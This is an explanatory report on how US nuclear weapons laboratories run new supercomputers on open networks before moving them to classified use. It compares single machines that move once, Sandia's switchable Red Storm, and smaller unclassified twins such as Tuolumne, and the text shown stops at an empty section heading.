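# Open Trial Periods and Unclassified Twins of US Nuclear Weapons Supercomputers, and Their Use as a Model for Isolating AI Training Clusters

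## Why weapons computers start on an open network

The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do their classified computing on networks that have no connection to the internet. When they buy a large new supercomputer, they usually run it on an unclassified network for some months first, during its *open period*. The laboratory then moves the machine to a classified network, and it stays there until the laboratory retires it. This one-time move is the *shift to classified use*. Many of these computers also have an *open twin*, a smaller machine of the same design that stays on an unclassified network permanently.

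El Capitan joined Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's unclassified network in fiscal year 2024, according to the lab's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024). The lab's *New Account Setup* now lists it as a classified system. Its open twin, Tuolumne, which the lab says is a tenth of El Capitan's size, is still unclassified.

The sequence is relevant to anyone who wants to train AI models on a cluster cut off from the internet. A new machine of that size needs a lot of fixing, much of it by outsiders, and the isolation that protects the finished work also keeps them out.

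### Simulation in place of testing

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, buys and runs the machines through its Advanced Simulation and Computing programme (ASC). Soon after the United States stopped test explosions in 1992, the department founded ASC's predecessor, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, to give the laboratories another way to judge whether the weapons would still work. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2025 included about $880 million for ASC's operations.

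Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon, and the laboratories must assess the condition of the stockpile every year. They use records of old tests, inspections of ageing weapons, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, but none of these is a nuclear test of the weapon as it is today. Weapons change as their materials age and as engineers replace parts to extend their lives. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's plan in 2024, every weapon in the stockpile was at some stage of this life-extension work. Each year the weapons differ a little more from the ones the laboratories exploded before 1992, and the laboratories have to use simulation to assess the effects of those differences.

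This takes very large computers, partly because the calculations are three-dimensional and finely resolved, and partly because one run is not enough. A designer wants to know how far a weapon is from failing and how wrong the calculation of that margin might be. The laboratories call this comparison "quantification of margins and uncertainties", and estimating the uncertainty generally means repeating a calculation with different inputs. One Livermore task for 2025 was to use experiments at two large research facilities to work out the uncertainty in plutonium's equation of state, which relates its pressure, density and temperature. Sandia's tasks that year included checking simulations of how a weapon heats up and wears away as it re-enters the atmosphere.

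All three laboratories use the largest machines, wherever they are housed, in campaigns that bring on a new set of programs every six months. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sierra* describes the work of that machine, El Capitan's predecessor, as simulation "in lieu of underground testing". According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026), the next large ASC machine, Mission, will run both conventional and AI-assisted simulations to help design, assess and certify weapons.

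Much of what runs on these computers is not secret. The operating system, compilers and job scheduler are ordinary software, some of it open source, and ASC also has unclassified physics programs. So a laboratory can run demanding work on a machine before putting any weapon design on it.

### The networks as a user meets them

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has an Open Computing Facility and a Secure Computing Facility (SCF), which it describes as "physically isolated" from the open facility. The open facility has two user zones, the Collaboration Zone and the Restricted Zone, which share some storage and other equipment.

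Most of the unclassified machines are in the Collaboration Zone. Users may store export-controlled data there, along with most kinds of "controlled unclassified information", the government's term for sensitive but unclassified material. They must keep out nuclear information that is unclassified but still needs protection. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Access Prerequisites* explains that most of the zone can be reached from the public internet. Users log in with a PIN and a one-time code from a token. University partners can have accounts, as can other outsiders whom a Livermore employee agrees to host. Foreign nationals are also eligible but must complete extra paperwork.

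This openness was deliberate. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used to keep its unclassified supercomputers on its internal network, together with staff desktops. In an undated bulletin, the laboratory announced that it would move them to a separate enclave, the Collaboration Zone, because new collaborations needed easier access from outside. Users of the zone would no longer need a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel into the laboratory. In exchange, Livermore restricted connections from the zone back to the desktops. A follow-up bulletin set the date on which nationals of "sensitive" countries, a group subject to tighter rules, could start using the zone.

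The Restricted Zone took the work that could not be done on a network open to such visitors. It has fewer and smaller machines, and it is allowed to hold the nuclear information that users must keep out of the Collaboration Zone, including material on naval reactors. Users need special approval and a separate token, and from outside they must connect through the VPN or an equivalent network at another weapons laboratory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones* allows users to log in from the Restricted Zone to the Collaboration Zone, but not the reverse.

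SCF users need a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's clearance for nuclear weapons secrets. The facility may hold information up to the level of Secret Restricted Data. "Restricted Data" is the legal category that covers weapon design. New users set a first password in person at the computing centre's help desk, or receive one by US mail if they work elsewhere. Livermore keeps a separate classified network, iSNSI, for secret national security information.

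Sandia National Laboratories has a similar arrangement. It describes the Sandia Restricted Network as a monitored network from which users can reach the internet, and the Sandia Classified Network as an environment for processing secrets on a "need to know" basis, which also requires a Q clearance. Staff who are off site can log in to the restricted network through a gateway, but *SNL Internal Webpages* lists off-site access to the classified network as "Not Available". Los Alamos names its networks by colour, with yellow and turquoise for unclassified work and red for classified.

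Livermore replicates many of its resources across zones. For the El Capitan generation, it installed a small early-access machine in each zone so that programmers could prepare their codes: Tioga in the Collaboration Zone, RZVernal in the Restricted Zone and Tenaya in the SCF.

### What an air gap separates

An air gap is the absence of any connection between a system and less trusted networks. In Nextgov's *Nuclear agency debuts highly secure network* (2008), NNSA's chief information officer, Linda Wilbanks, called the agency's new classified network "airwalled", with no physical connection to the internet. She also said that nobody had ever breached NNSA's classified networks, though an official in her position might not have been free to say otherwise.

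The classified computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Los Alamos are connected to each other, rather than each standing alone in a locked room. A user on a classified machine at Livermore can log in to Crossroads, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos about 900 miles away, without typing a second password. Livermore's *Connecting LANL HPC Platforms* gives the commands and points to scripts for copying files between the two sites over SecureNet, the classified link.

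*Sandia HPC Network Infrastructure* (Naegle, 2008) describes how NNSA connected Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia's two sites in New Mexico and California over 10-gigabit lines leased from Qwest, a commercial telephone company. Each site had four encryptors, devices that scramble outgoing data and unscramble incoming data. Each encryptor handled one gigabit per second, and the four together carried a single encrypted stream. A later poster from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 100 gigabits per second for the classified link and the same for a separate unclassified one. The classified data therefore leaves the building and passes through a telephone company's equipment, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading it between the sites.

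The wider classified community is large. *The NNSA Enterprise Secure Network* (Brown, 2011) counted 20 sites on NNSA's general classified network, including the weapons plants, a White House office and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Controlled gateways linked it to other organisations' networks. At the British gateway, a trained reviewer checked each file before the British side could fetch it, and staff moved data to and from Britain's own systems on physical media. A gateway to the Pentagon's secret network was due to open that year and would offer email and web browsing behind filters and virus checks. In June 2026, NNSA announced a classified cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, to connect its scattered sites (NNSA, 2026).

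An intruder on the internet has no ordinary network route into such a system, but the gap gives no protection against a cleared employee who means harm or an infected file that somebody carries across. The virus checks and the reviewers are there to guard against those threats.

### Why the move goes one way

The rule for information follows from what each network may hold. The SCF's classification limit is a maximum, so it can also hold unclassified files, and Livermore's FastFIS service transfers files from the unclassified side up to iSNSI. The two open zones may not hold anything classified, so before a file can move down, someone has to establish that it contains no secrets, which is hard to do for a large simulation output.

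The same asymmetry applies to hardware. A supercomputer that has run only unclassified work carries no secrets when it moves to a classified network, but after its first classified job it may hold copies of secret data in many places. Ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but disks and flash storage keep theirs, and a modern machine contains a lot of storage. In *The Road to El Capitan*, Auten and Epperly describe storage units called Rabbits, which sit close to El Capitan's processors and hold a program's data while it runs. Programs also save checkpoints, snapshots from which they can restart after a failure, and a checkpoint of a weapons calculation would be about as sensitive as the calculation itself. System logs are a less obvious risk because they record the names of users, programs and files, and sometimes partial details of errors.

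To return the machine to the open network, a laboratory would have to show that none of these parts had kept classified data, or remove the ones that might have. Los Alamos reports that it tracks the classified removable media in its ASC storage systems from creation to destruction, which suggests how seriously the laboratories take storage. That rule covers media, not whole computers, so the rest of the argument is an inference from how the machines are built, but it fits what the laboratories do. When Livermore's Sequoia finished its move in 2013, R&D World's *NNSA Sequoia Supercomputer Transitions to Classified Work* (2013) reported that the machine was now exclusively for ASC, and Sierra was a classified machine when it was due for retirement. A machine can go back and forth if engineers plan for it from the start, as they did with Sandia's Red Storm, which had connections to a classified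 and an unclassified network and which *Red Storm Infrastructure* calls "dual-headed".

For a machine without that design, it makes sense for the laboratory to start with the work that is easier on an open network. The manufacturer's engineers can work on the hardware without Q clearances and discuss its faults freely with colleagues at their company. The laboratory can run the tests that the contract requires before it accepts the machine, and outside scientists can use the full system for unclassified research, which also tests it under heavy use. ASC's plans for El Capitan required Livermore to test the machine's hardware and software for correctness and reliability, and to demonstrate at least three unclassified ASC programs on it, before it could join the classified environment. After a machine makes that move, university partners and others without clearances can no longer log in to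 it, so they need the open twin, which has similar hardware, to write and test their code.

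## One switchable machine, one that moves, or a pair

A laboratory can provide large computers for both classified and unclassified work in three ways. It can build one machine and switch processors between the classified and unclassified networks as demand changes, as Sandia did with ASCI Red and Red Storm. It can buy one machine and move it to the classified network after an open period, as Livermore did with Sequoia. Or it can buy a pair, with an open twin beside the classified machine. Livermore combined the last two approaches by moving El Capitan to the classified network after an open period and buying Tuolumne as its open twin.

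A switchable machine gives uncleared users most of an expensive computer whenever classified work doesn't need it. A machine that moves once needs no special hardware, and it goes only from the open network to the classified one, which is the easy direction to secure. With a pair, no processor has to move between the networks, and uncleared users always have a machine they can log in to.

A laboratory can also put a machine straight onto the classified network. Livermore's ASCI White was on the lab's internal classified network in 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Lab's speedster paces at a rate of 12.3 TFLOPS* (2000). This doesn't disadvantage cleared users, but everyone else has to use another computer.

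### Sandia's argument for switching

*Architectural Requirements for the Red Storm Computing System* (Tomkins and Camp, 2003) explains that Sandia's programmers developed almost all of their code on the unclassified side, while much of the calculation was classified. The weapons computing programme also had to provide large-scale unclassified computing for its university partners. Tomkins and Camp concluded that the "only practical way" to meet all these needs was to switch a large fraction of Red Storm between the two sides. Their argument takes up a single paragraph, which does not give the costs of the alternatives.

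The programmers needed a large unclassified machine because a code that runs well on a few processors can run badly on thousands. Tomkins and Camp gave the example of a code that gets only 10% of the ideal speed-up on 1,000 processors. Raising that to 50% would make the code five times as fast, whereas making each processor ten times faster would help far less. To find and fix such inefficiency, a programmer has to run the code on many processors at once.

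Later figures fit their description of the users. *FY07 Red Storm Accomplishments in Review* (Ballance, 2007) lists 344 active accounts on Red Storm's unclassified side and 233 on its classified side in October 2007. All 21 university accounts and all four accounts belonging to Cray, the manufacturer, were on the unclassified side.

### How the switch worked

Sandia had already built one switchable machine, ASCI Red, which cost $55 million and was the first computer to perform a trillion operations per second. It filled 84 cabinets in 1997, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*. Processors occupied 76 of them, and the other eight were "disconnect cabinets" that divided the machine so that classified and unclassified calculations could run at the same time.

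Sandia designed Red Storm to replace ASCI Red, and Cray built it. It went into operation in 2005. *Red Storm* (Tomkins 2008) describes the machine's switching as based on ASCI Red's, a design NNSA already knew. This is usually called *red/black switching*, where red means classified and black means unclassified.

The machine had two network heads, one at each end and one for each network. Each head was a group of service nodes, which handled logins, files and network traffic. Between the heads were 10,368 compute nodes, which did the calculations. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2006) divides these into 2,688 that were normally classified, 4,992 that were switchable and 2,688 that were normally unclassified, or roughly a quarter, a half and a quarter.

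The compute nodes formed a mesh in which each node had direct links only to its neighbours, which made the machine fairly easy to divide. Sandia Corporation's patent *Interconnection arrangement of routers of processor boards in array of cabinets* describes links that run from cabinet to cabinet along each row, with disconnect cabinets to separate classified from unclassified users. On Red Storm, the disconnect cabinets stood on both sides of the switchable middle section. When staff connected that section to one end of the machine, they disconnected it from the other. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm Case Study* (2019) calls the separation a "physical air gap".

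The quarters at the ends could change sides too, so either network could have the whole machine. Stearley and Ballance (2006), in *A Preliminary Report on Red Storm RAS Performance*, list four typical configurations:

| Configuration | Unclassified compute nodes | Classified compute nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified Jumbo | 10,368 | 0 |
| Unclassified Large | 7,680 | 2,688 |
| Classified Large | 2,688 | 7,680 |
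| Classified Jumbo | 0 | 10,368 |

In normal operation, one side had three-quarters of the compute nodes and the other had a quarter. When a side had none, its users could still log in and reach their files because its service nodes and disks kept running.

Tomkins says a changeover took about an hour. It could be that quick because there was little to clear. The processing cabinets had no hard drives, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world's most efficient in two of six categories* points out, so nobody had to move or wipe disks. More generally, Tomkins says the switchable parts had "no persistent state that can be written from the Classified side", meaning that a classified program could not leave data there that would survive a loss of power.

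That left working memory, which a shutdown clears. The switch probably also interrupted any work running on the affected nodes. Cray's software calculated routes through the mesh at startup, so changing the mesh's size would have required a restart. Stearley and Ballance note that a restart killed all running jobs.

Everything that stored data stayed on its own side. Each network began with 170 terabytes of disk, and each end had its own management workstations. Sandia had to destroy failed classified disks on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer, so it asked for a special warranty. The duplication went beyond Red Storm itself. *Red Storm Infrastructure* describes two support clusters for displaying and archiving results, one for each network, and two servers for compiling programs.

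### What Sandia used it for

According to Tomkins, switching let Sandia balance the load between the two sides and gave staff more flexibility during upgrades and maintenance. Judging by Ballance's log for the year from October 2006, the flexibility seems to have mattered more, at least that year.

The log divides the year into 22 periods, separated by changes of configuration. Nineteen of them fell in the first four months, when Sandia was bringing a fifth row of cabinets and new dual-core processors into service. Ballance put the list under the heading "Red-Black Switching Facilitates Upgrades". After 2 February the machine changed configuration only twice, on 7 and 11 June. Two periods, of 125 and 111 days, make up nearly two-thirds of the year. If Sandia had been moving processors to wherever the queue was longer, the log would probably show more changes after 2 February.

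To upgrade the machine, staff shrank one side to its small configuration and made the change there first, at the lowest security level. If it worked, they extended it to the large configuration and then to the whole machine. They installed new system software in a similar way. One release reached the unclassified side in April 2007 and the classified side on 7 June, the day of one of the two late changes.

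The arrangement did give open users very large runs. A soot formation project in Ballance's review ran a simulation on 7,920 nodes, while the small configuration at that time had 3,360. The project later moved to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which does civilian science, so it was presumably unclassified.

### Dark Storm

In early 2008 Sandia reserved Red Storm for several weeks for a secret mission, later revealed to be the Navy's destruction of a failing satellite. The success persuaded NNSA to offer the machine to other national security agencies. *Dark Storm* (Noe, Ballance and colleagues, 2010) describes the configuration that Sandia developed for them. More than one agency would use the machine, all at a higher classification than the weapons programme, and their data could never be allowed to mix.

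Two separate sets of disks were no longer enough. Sandia's engineers judged that wiping the disks between customers was "not viable (or sufficient)" for file systems holding petabytes (millions of gigabytes), so they took the storage out of the machine altogether. Each customer would have a separate storage cluster, which staff would connect to Red Storm for that customer's turn and disconnect afterwards. Staff would also swap the machine's startup disk and management workstation. Naegle had outlined the idea in 2008 as a way for several isolated programmes to share the processors in dedicated time slots.

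For the prototype, Sandia turned an old Linux cluster into a file server and reused disks from Red Storm's unclassified side, which it had already retired. The processors were easy to adapt, and programs calculated at exactly the same rate as before. Storage was harder, as the prototype moved only a little over 12 gigabytes per second, compared with 46 for Red Storm's internal disks. Programmers had to limit how many nodes wrote their results at once, and until a software fix in January 2010, some runs stalled for hours. Sandia did the main testing on an unclassified network, where it could exchange logs with outside engineers.

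Sandia also gave up some of the machine's capacity for security. It ran Dark Storm for one user or one project team at a time, and Noe and colleagues wrote that full use of the system was "less valuable than protecting the information being analyzed". In 2010 Sandia had not yet demonstrated the system with more than one customer. Dark Storm is good evidence that diskless processors can serve a new network without a redesign, but weaker evidence that several groups who must not see each other's data can share a machine efficiently.

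### Cost, idle time, leaks and scale

Sandia spent $77.5 million on developing and building Red Storm, according to its *Red Storm upgrade lifts Sandia supercomputer to 2nd in world*. Cabinet counts give a rough idea of how much of the hardware was for switching. By 2008 Red Storm had 20 switch cabinets and 135 compute cabinets, or about one for every seven, according to Sandia's *Red Storm*. ASCI Red had roughly one for every ten. A switch cabinet contains no processors and probably costs less than a compute cabinet, but Sandia also paid for two sets of disks and service nodes.

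A small twin like Tuolumne adds about a tenth to the number of processors and needs its own storage. So switching may not have been much cheaper than buying a small twin, though it was certainly cheaper than buying a second full-size machine. A single machine that moves costs the least, since the laboratory buys one set of everything.

A switchable machine should waste the least computing time, because idle processors can go to whichever side needs them. In practice each change took an hour and disrupted running work, so switching made sense only for shifts in demand that lasted days or weeks. With a pair, the split is fixed at purchase, so idle time on the open twin can't be used for classified work. Cleared staff can run unclassified problems on the classified machine when it has room, but uncleared staff can't use it. A machine that moves serves one side at a time, so the weapons programme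 has to wait its turn, although some of that wait is spent on repairs and testing that any new machine needs.

Switching looks worst on the risk of a leak. Processors that had just held weapons data went back to people without clearances, and staff had to get the procedure right every time. The configuration changed 21 times in Ballance's year. A machine that moves needs only one change, to the more secure network, and a pair needs none.

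Sandia's precautions were strong, but they only guarded against data leaving the classified side. Tomkins's rule prevents the classified side from writing lasting data to the shared parts, but it contains no such restriction on the unclassified side. Sandia installed new firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware, on the unclassified side first. In principle, an attacker who tampered with it there could have reached classified work after the next switch. The same danger applies to any machine that starts in unclassified use and then moves to classified work, but the laboratory can inspect everything on such a machine once, before the move.

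For open users who need full scale, a switchable machine was the best of the three options. They could use all of Red Storm repeatedly for as long as it was shared. Sandia National Laboratories reported that one researcher completed a year's worth of calculations in a month. A machine that moves gives open users full scale only once, for a few months, and a small twin cannot provide it.

But unclassified users had that access only as long as NNSA's priorities allowed it. The weapons programme could take all the processors in an hour, and by 2010 Sandia had retired the unclassified side. A separate unclassified twin is harder to take away, because using it for classified work would mean moving it permanently.

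### Whether switching was the only practical way

Later pairs show that a laboratory can support unclassified programmers and university partners without switching a machine between classified and unclassified work, provided they accept a smaller machine. That would have been a bigger sacrifice in 2003, when a tenth of the original Red Storm would have been about 1,000 processors and ASCI Red already had 9,072. El Capitan performs more than a quintillion operations per second, so a tenth of it is hundreds of times faster than Red Storm at its fastest. The smaller machine cannot reproduce faults that appear only at full size, but it is large enough for much serious work.

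Some open users could also run their work elsewhere, as the soot project did when it moved to Oak Ridge. Tomkins and Camp were therefore right only if Sandia itself had to offer unclassified users a large share of its biggest machine repeatedly and could not afford a second one.

The documented reasons for the end of switching have little to do with its merits, which Noe and colleagues were still praising as late as 2010. They recount that a 2007 NNSA decision took Sandia out of the rotation for ASC's *capability machines*, which were meant for single jobs that use most of the processors. Sandia had designed both ASCI Red and Red Storm, so the laboratory with the most experience of switching would no longer host the programme's largest computers. NNSA then directed Sandia to turn a weapons computing facility into a centre for wider national security work. Sandia National Laboratories' *National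 Security Computing Center open for business* names Red Storm as the centre's main computer and says the centre is for classified applications. Sandia retired the machine in 2012.

The switchable design also never spread beyond Sandia's machines. Cray developed Red Storm into a successful commercial line, but in 2010 Red Storm was still the only one of nearly eighty installed systems that could switch. At least one other weapons laboratory, Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, bought a system without the feature. This was probably because most buyers had no use for the custom hardware and procedures that switching required, and a small twin from the same production line was simpler to order.

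Changes in hardware probably made switching harder as well. Red Storm's processing cabinets stored no data, but El Capitan's Rabbit storage units are close to its processors. To switch such a machine, a laboratory would need a second set of Rabbits or a trusted way to clear the first set every time.

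## How large the open twin should be and what it can test

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) bought an open twin for each of its last three flagship supercomputers. The twins have shrunk from a quarter of the classified machine's size to a tenth, so LLNL doesn't seem to have followed a fixed ratio.

| Classified machine | Nodes | Peak petaflops | Open twin | Nodes | Peak petaflops | Twin's relative size |
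|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 98,304 | 20.1 | Vulcan | 24,576 | 5.0 | 25% |
| Sierra | 4,320 | 125.6 | Lassen | 792 | 23.0 | 18% |
| El Capitan (at its debut) | 11,136 | 2,792.9 | Tuolumne | 1,152 | 288.9 | 10% |

A petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. A node is one self-contained computer inside the machine. Nodes differ so much between generations that node counts can be compared only within a pair. The figures for Sequoia and Vulcan come from LLNL's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* (2017), and those for Sierra and Lassen from LLNL's later *Livermore Computing Systems Summary*.

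In the latest pair, Tuolumne has 10.3% of El Capitan's nodes and, because the nodes are identical, the same share of its peak speed. Each node has four AMD MI300A processors and a peak speed of 0.2508 petaflops, so Tuolumne's 1,152 nodes come to 288.9 petaflops. LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 processors for El Capitan, which works out to 11,136 nodes and 2,792.9 petaflops.

El Capitan has grown a little since then. According to Lockwood's technical notes page *El Capitan*, the machine had 87 cabinets at its debut and 88 in November 2025, and the extra one was probably the original test system. LLNL now lists 90 cabinets and 11,520 nodes, which makes Tuolumne exactly a tenth of its size.

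In 2023 Bronis de Supinski, chief technology officer of Livermore's computing centre, told an interviewer that Tuolumne would be "roughly between 10 percent to 15 percent the size of El Capitan". Data Center Dynamics reported that the laboratory then expected El Capitan to reach a little over two exaflops. Tuolumne would have been 14% the size of a two-exaflop machine, but El Capitan turned out faster, which put Tuolumne at the bottom of de Supinski's range.

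Open users have still done well in absolute terms. Lassen was slightly faster than Sequoia, the previous classified flagship, and Tuolumne is more than twice as fast as Sierra. But unclassified machines' share of the computing centre's total peak speed fell from 32% in May 2017 to 12% after El Capitan arrived.

### What has to match

The processors, the network between the nodes and the system software have to be the same on both machines, or a result on one won't reliably predict the result on the other. In June 2024, LLNL ran a standard speed test on one cabinet each of El Capitan, Tuolumne and RZAdams, a smaller related system in the Restricted Zone. Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list* (2024) reported that all three had identical components and each scored 19.65 petaflops.

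The open twin's processors matter partly because of compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a particular chip. John Gyllenhaal, who leads the laboratory's compiler team for these machines, told Auten and Epperly that "large-scale codes often break compilers". Staff can use the twin to show compiler bugs to the manufacturer's engineers, but only if it has the same chips and compiler version as the classified machine.

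The network determines how long nodes wait for each other's results, so a code tuned for one network may be slow on another. El Capitan and Tuolumne both use the Slingshot network, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). They also run the same operating system and the same job scheduler, Flux, and have eight Rabbit storage units in every cabinet.

The twin can differ in size and in many things outside the nodes. El Capitan's main file system is Merced, and Tuolumne's is Yuba. Both file systems run the same software, but Merced is the largest the computing centre has ever had. The two machines also have different users and different limits on job size.

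A closely matched twin can also be joined to the main machine while both are on the open network. During Vulcan's early testing, LLNL joined it to Sequoia for a simulation with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. According to LLNL's *Lawrence Livermore's Vulcan brings 5 petaflops computing power to collaborations with industry*, the combined system set a world record of 504 billion simulated events per second.

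### The small machines that came first

Programmers did not wait for Tuolumne to start preparing for El Capitan. They had spent years adapting their codes to Sierra's graphics processors (GPUs), which came from NVIDIA, and El Capitan's processors would come from AMD. LLNL therefore installed a series of early-access machines, each with a newer AMD chip. Draeger (2025), in *El Capitan Update*, gives the sequence:

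| Year | Machine | AMD processor |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RZWhamo | MI60 |
| 2021 | RZNevada | MI100 |
| 2022 | RZVernal | MI250 |
| 2024 | RZAdams | MI300A |
| 2024 | Tuolumne | MI300A |

RZAdams and Tuolumne are permanent machines, but they came at the end of the same sequence.

The machines of 2020 to 2022 were useful even though they had the wrong chip. Teams could use them to move their codes from NVIDIA's programming tools to AMD's and report faults in the compilers. In *Scaling El Capitan*, Hill (2025) compared the staff time needed to move four physics codes with the time the same codes had needed for Sierra. The time fell by a factor of 12 to 41, depending on the code. Hill gives most of the credit to software that the laboratory had written for Sierra, which lets programmers keep a single version of a code for different processors. The teams found out that this software worked by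 using it on the early-access machines.

In the MI250 generation, the CPU and GPU had separate memories, and programs had to copy data between them. In the MI300A, they share a single memory, so programmers could not test that arrangement properly until 2024.

The early machines were also small. RZVernal has 38 nodes, Tioga has 32, and Tenaya has 24. Matt Leininger, who led the work on El Capitan's network, told Auten and Epperly that staff used most of the early-access machines for tests on one node or a few. Another early-access machine, Hetchy, received the first prototype Rabbit, and LLNL planned to keep it for testing software updates before installing them on El Capitan.

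Draeger called Tuolumne the teams' "first access to more than a handful of compute nodes". So Tuolumne was the first place they could see how their codes behaved when hundreds of nodes with the final chip exchanged data.

Tuolumne was not a full rehearsal for El Capitan, however, because the two arrived together. *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) described Tuolumne as still in "early access" in March 2025, the month El Capitan was to leave the open network. LLNL's *LC Systems Update* (2018) likewise scheduled Lassen's acceptance after Sierra's. A twin that arrives with or after the large machine is most useful once the large machine has left the open network. Anyone who wants early warning of hardware and software faults also needs an early-access machine, or has to buy the twin first.

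### Which faults appear at a tenth of the size

Many faults don't depend on scale. In one case from Hill's results, the developers of ALE3D, one of the laboratory's physics codes, had turned off a feature that combines results on the GPUs within a node, because a bug made it unreliable. A bug like that should be reproducible on a single node of Tuolumne or of a much smaller machine, as should most compiler bugs. A single node should also be enough for most of the work of making a code run faster on the processor.

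Other faults appear only when a code runs on hundreds of nodes. For example, some parts of a calculation may finish long before others, or messages between nodes may pile up. Tuolumne is large enough to expose many of these faults. Developers can also use it to see trends as they add nodes. If the time a code spends on communication doubles between 128 and 256 nodes, and again at 512, they know they have a problem before they try 5,000.

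A trend is not much help with a fault that appears suddenly. Hill reported two oddities from tests on El Capitan. The Ares code's result at about 8,000 nodes was out of line with its others, probably because of a single bad node. The MARBL code's results at about 10,000 nodes were off, probably because of a known performance problem in sending messages between pairs of nodes. Both runs used several times more nodes than Tuolumne has.

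Rare hardware failures, like the bad node, become common on a large machine. Suppose a node fails once in five years on average. A 24-hour job on 256 nodes would have a 13% chance of losing one, while a 24-hour job on all of El Capitan would lose about six. A program's checkpoint schedule could therefore seem adequate on the twin but fail on the full machine.

A shared file system can also cause trouble when a program starts on thousands of nodes, because every copy of the program searches it for the files it needs. LeGendre and Bertsch (2025), in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*, explain that this can overwhelm the file system, delaying the program and slowing down everyone else using it. LLNL addresses this with Spindle, a tool that works out which files a program needs and copies them to storage close to the nodes. El Capitan is the first machine to run Spindle by default. Tuolumne could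 probably produce a milder form of the problem, but its file system is different, so the number of nodes at which trouble started there would be a poor guide to the number on El Capitan.

A larger twin would not have solved this. BlueGene/L, a Livermore machine of the mid-2000s, had 64 racks and 65,536 nodes. Before the full machine ran, one 32-rack half was already working at Livermore and the other at IBM's plant in Rochester. IBM's *The Evolution of the Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (2005) reports that getting all 64 racks running "was not that difficult", but that new problems became more evident at that size and needed software workarounds. A twin half the size of the full machine could therefore miss such problems, and so could a smaller one. The only reliable way to find them is to run the full machine, which is a strong reason to run it in the open before moving it.

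The size of a test on the twin depends on the rules for sharing it as much as on the hardware. According to LLNL, an ordinary job on Tuolumne can use at most 256 nodes for 24 hours. LLNL's *El Capitan* lists a limit of 4,150 nodes for El Capitan's normal queue, and a separate queue takes jobs of 4,096 or more. So the largest ordinary job on the twin uses about a sixteenth as many nodes as the largest job in El Capitan's normal queue, or about 2% of all El Capitan's nodes.

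When Tuolumne was new, England and colleagues told users they could ask the help desk for larger or longer jobs. But even a job on all 1,100 of its ordinary batch nodes would be about a quarter the size of the largest job El Capitan's normal queue allows. LeGendre and Bertsch list three unclassified calculations that teams ran to show El Capitan was ready. Two used 2,048 nodes and the other used 4,096, so none could have run at that size on Tuolumne.

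### Who uses the twin and who pays

Most of the work on the twins is ordinary science and engineering, and little of it is a trial run for the classified machine. De Supinski expected El Capitan to do "nearly exclusively" weapons work and Tuolumne to serve a wider range of sciences. Digital Engineering's *AMD Powers Fast Supercomputer, El Capitan* lists climate modelling, earthquake modelling, biosecurity and drug discovery among Tuolumne's uses.

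Vulcan had a more commercial role. The Register (2012) called it a "second helping" from IBM, ordered just after Sequoia started up, although LLNL bought both machines under the same contract. The laboratory set aside 1.5 of Vulcan's 5 petaflops for NNSA's work on American economic competitiveness, and companies could use the machine for proprietary research. The remaining capacity went to NNSA research programmes, university partners and the laboratory's own scientists. LLNL said Vulcan increased the computing available for outside collaborations about tenfold.

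The funding reflects this mixture of users. LLNL lists ASC, the weapons computing programme, as the only programme behind Sequoia, Sierra and El Capitan. Their twins also have support from Multiprogrammatic and Institutional Computing (M&IC), which provides computers for the laboratory's other programmes and independent researchers. Tuolumne has a third backer, which LLNL lists only as "Bio". Staff compete for time through internal programmes, and outside collaborators can buy time on M&IC systems, according to LLNL's *Description of Facilities and Resources*.

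Weapons scientists also need open machines. In Carnes, McCoy and Seager (2006), *2005 White Paper on Institutional Capability Computing Requirements*, Bert Still of the laboratory's plasma physics group explained why his team, which modelled laser experiments, relied on them. The experimenters kept their data on the unclassified networks. The team could report results to sponsors and other physicists much more easily from there, and colleagues at other institutions could work with the team only there.

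The same white paper describes a shortage of open computing. In 2004 the laboratory bought an unclassified machine called Thunder and reserved it for perhaps ten projects with very large calculations. Most scientists gained nothing from it, and an advisory group complained of a serious shortage of mid-sized computing. Carnes and colleagues proposed splitting future capacity equally between very large jobs and everyday ones. Tuolumne's 256-node limit looks like a similar compromise. It stops a few users from taking over the machine but makes large tests harder to arrange.

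### Retiring a pair together

LLNL shut down Sierra, Lassen and their small Restricted Zone counterpart, RZAnsel, at 8 a.m. on 30 September 2025. It warned users that it would remove the three machines' file systems on 3 November and that they were responsible for moving anything they wanted to keep. Until then, they could reach their files through other clusters. Gonsiorowski (2025), in *LC User Meeting*, confirmed in mid-October that all three machines were no longer in service.

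The previous pair, Sequoia and its open twin Vulcan, did not retire at the same time. In August 2018 LLNL planned to retire Vulcan that November, replace it with Lassen and RZAnsel, and keep Sequoia until about October 2019. It published its notice of Sequoia's retirement in September 2019. If Vulcan left on schedule, Sequoia ran for most of its last year without an open machine of the same design.

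That probably did little harm, since by then programmers were working on codes for Sierra. It would be a bigger problem midway through a machine's life, because there would be no open machine on which a new bug could show up. El Capitan's system software lead, Trent D'Hooge, told Auten and Epperly that the laboratory's choice of operating system would let it run the machine for at least ten years. Tuolumne will be fully useful as a twin only if it lasts about as long and receives the same updates.

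### The same money spent on the classified machine

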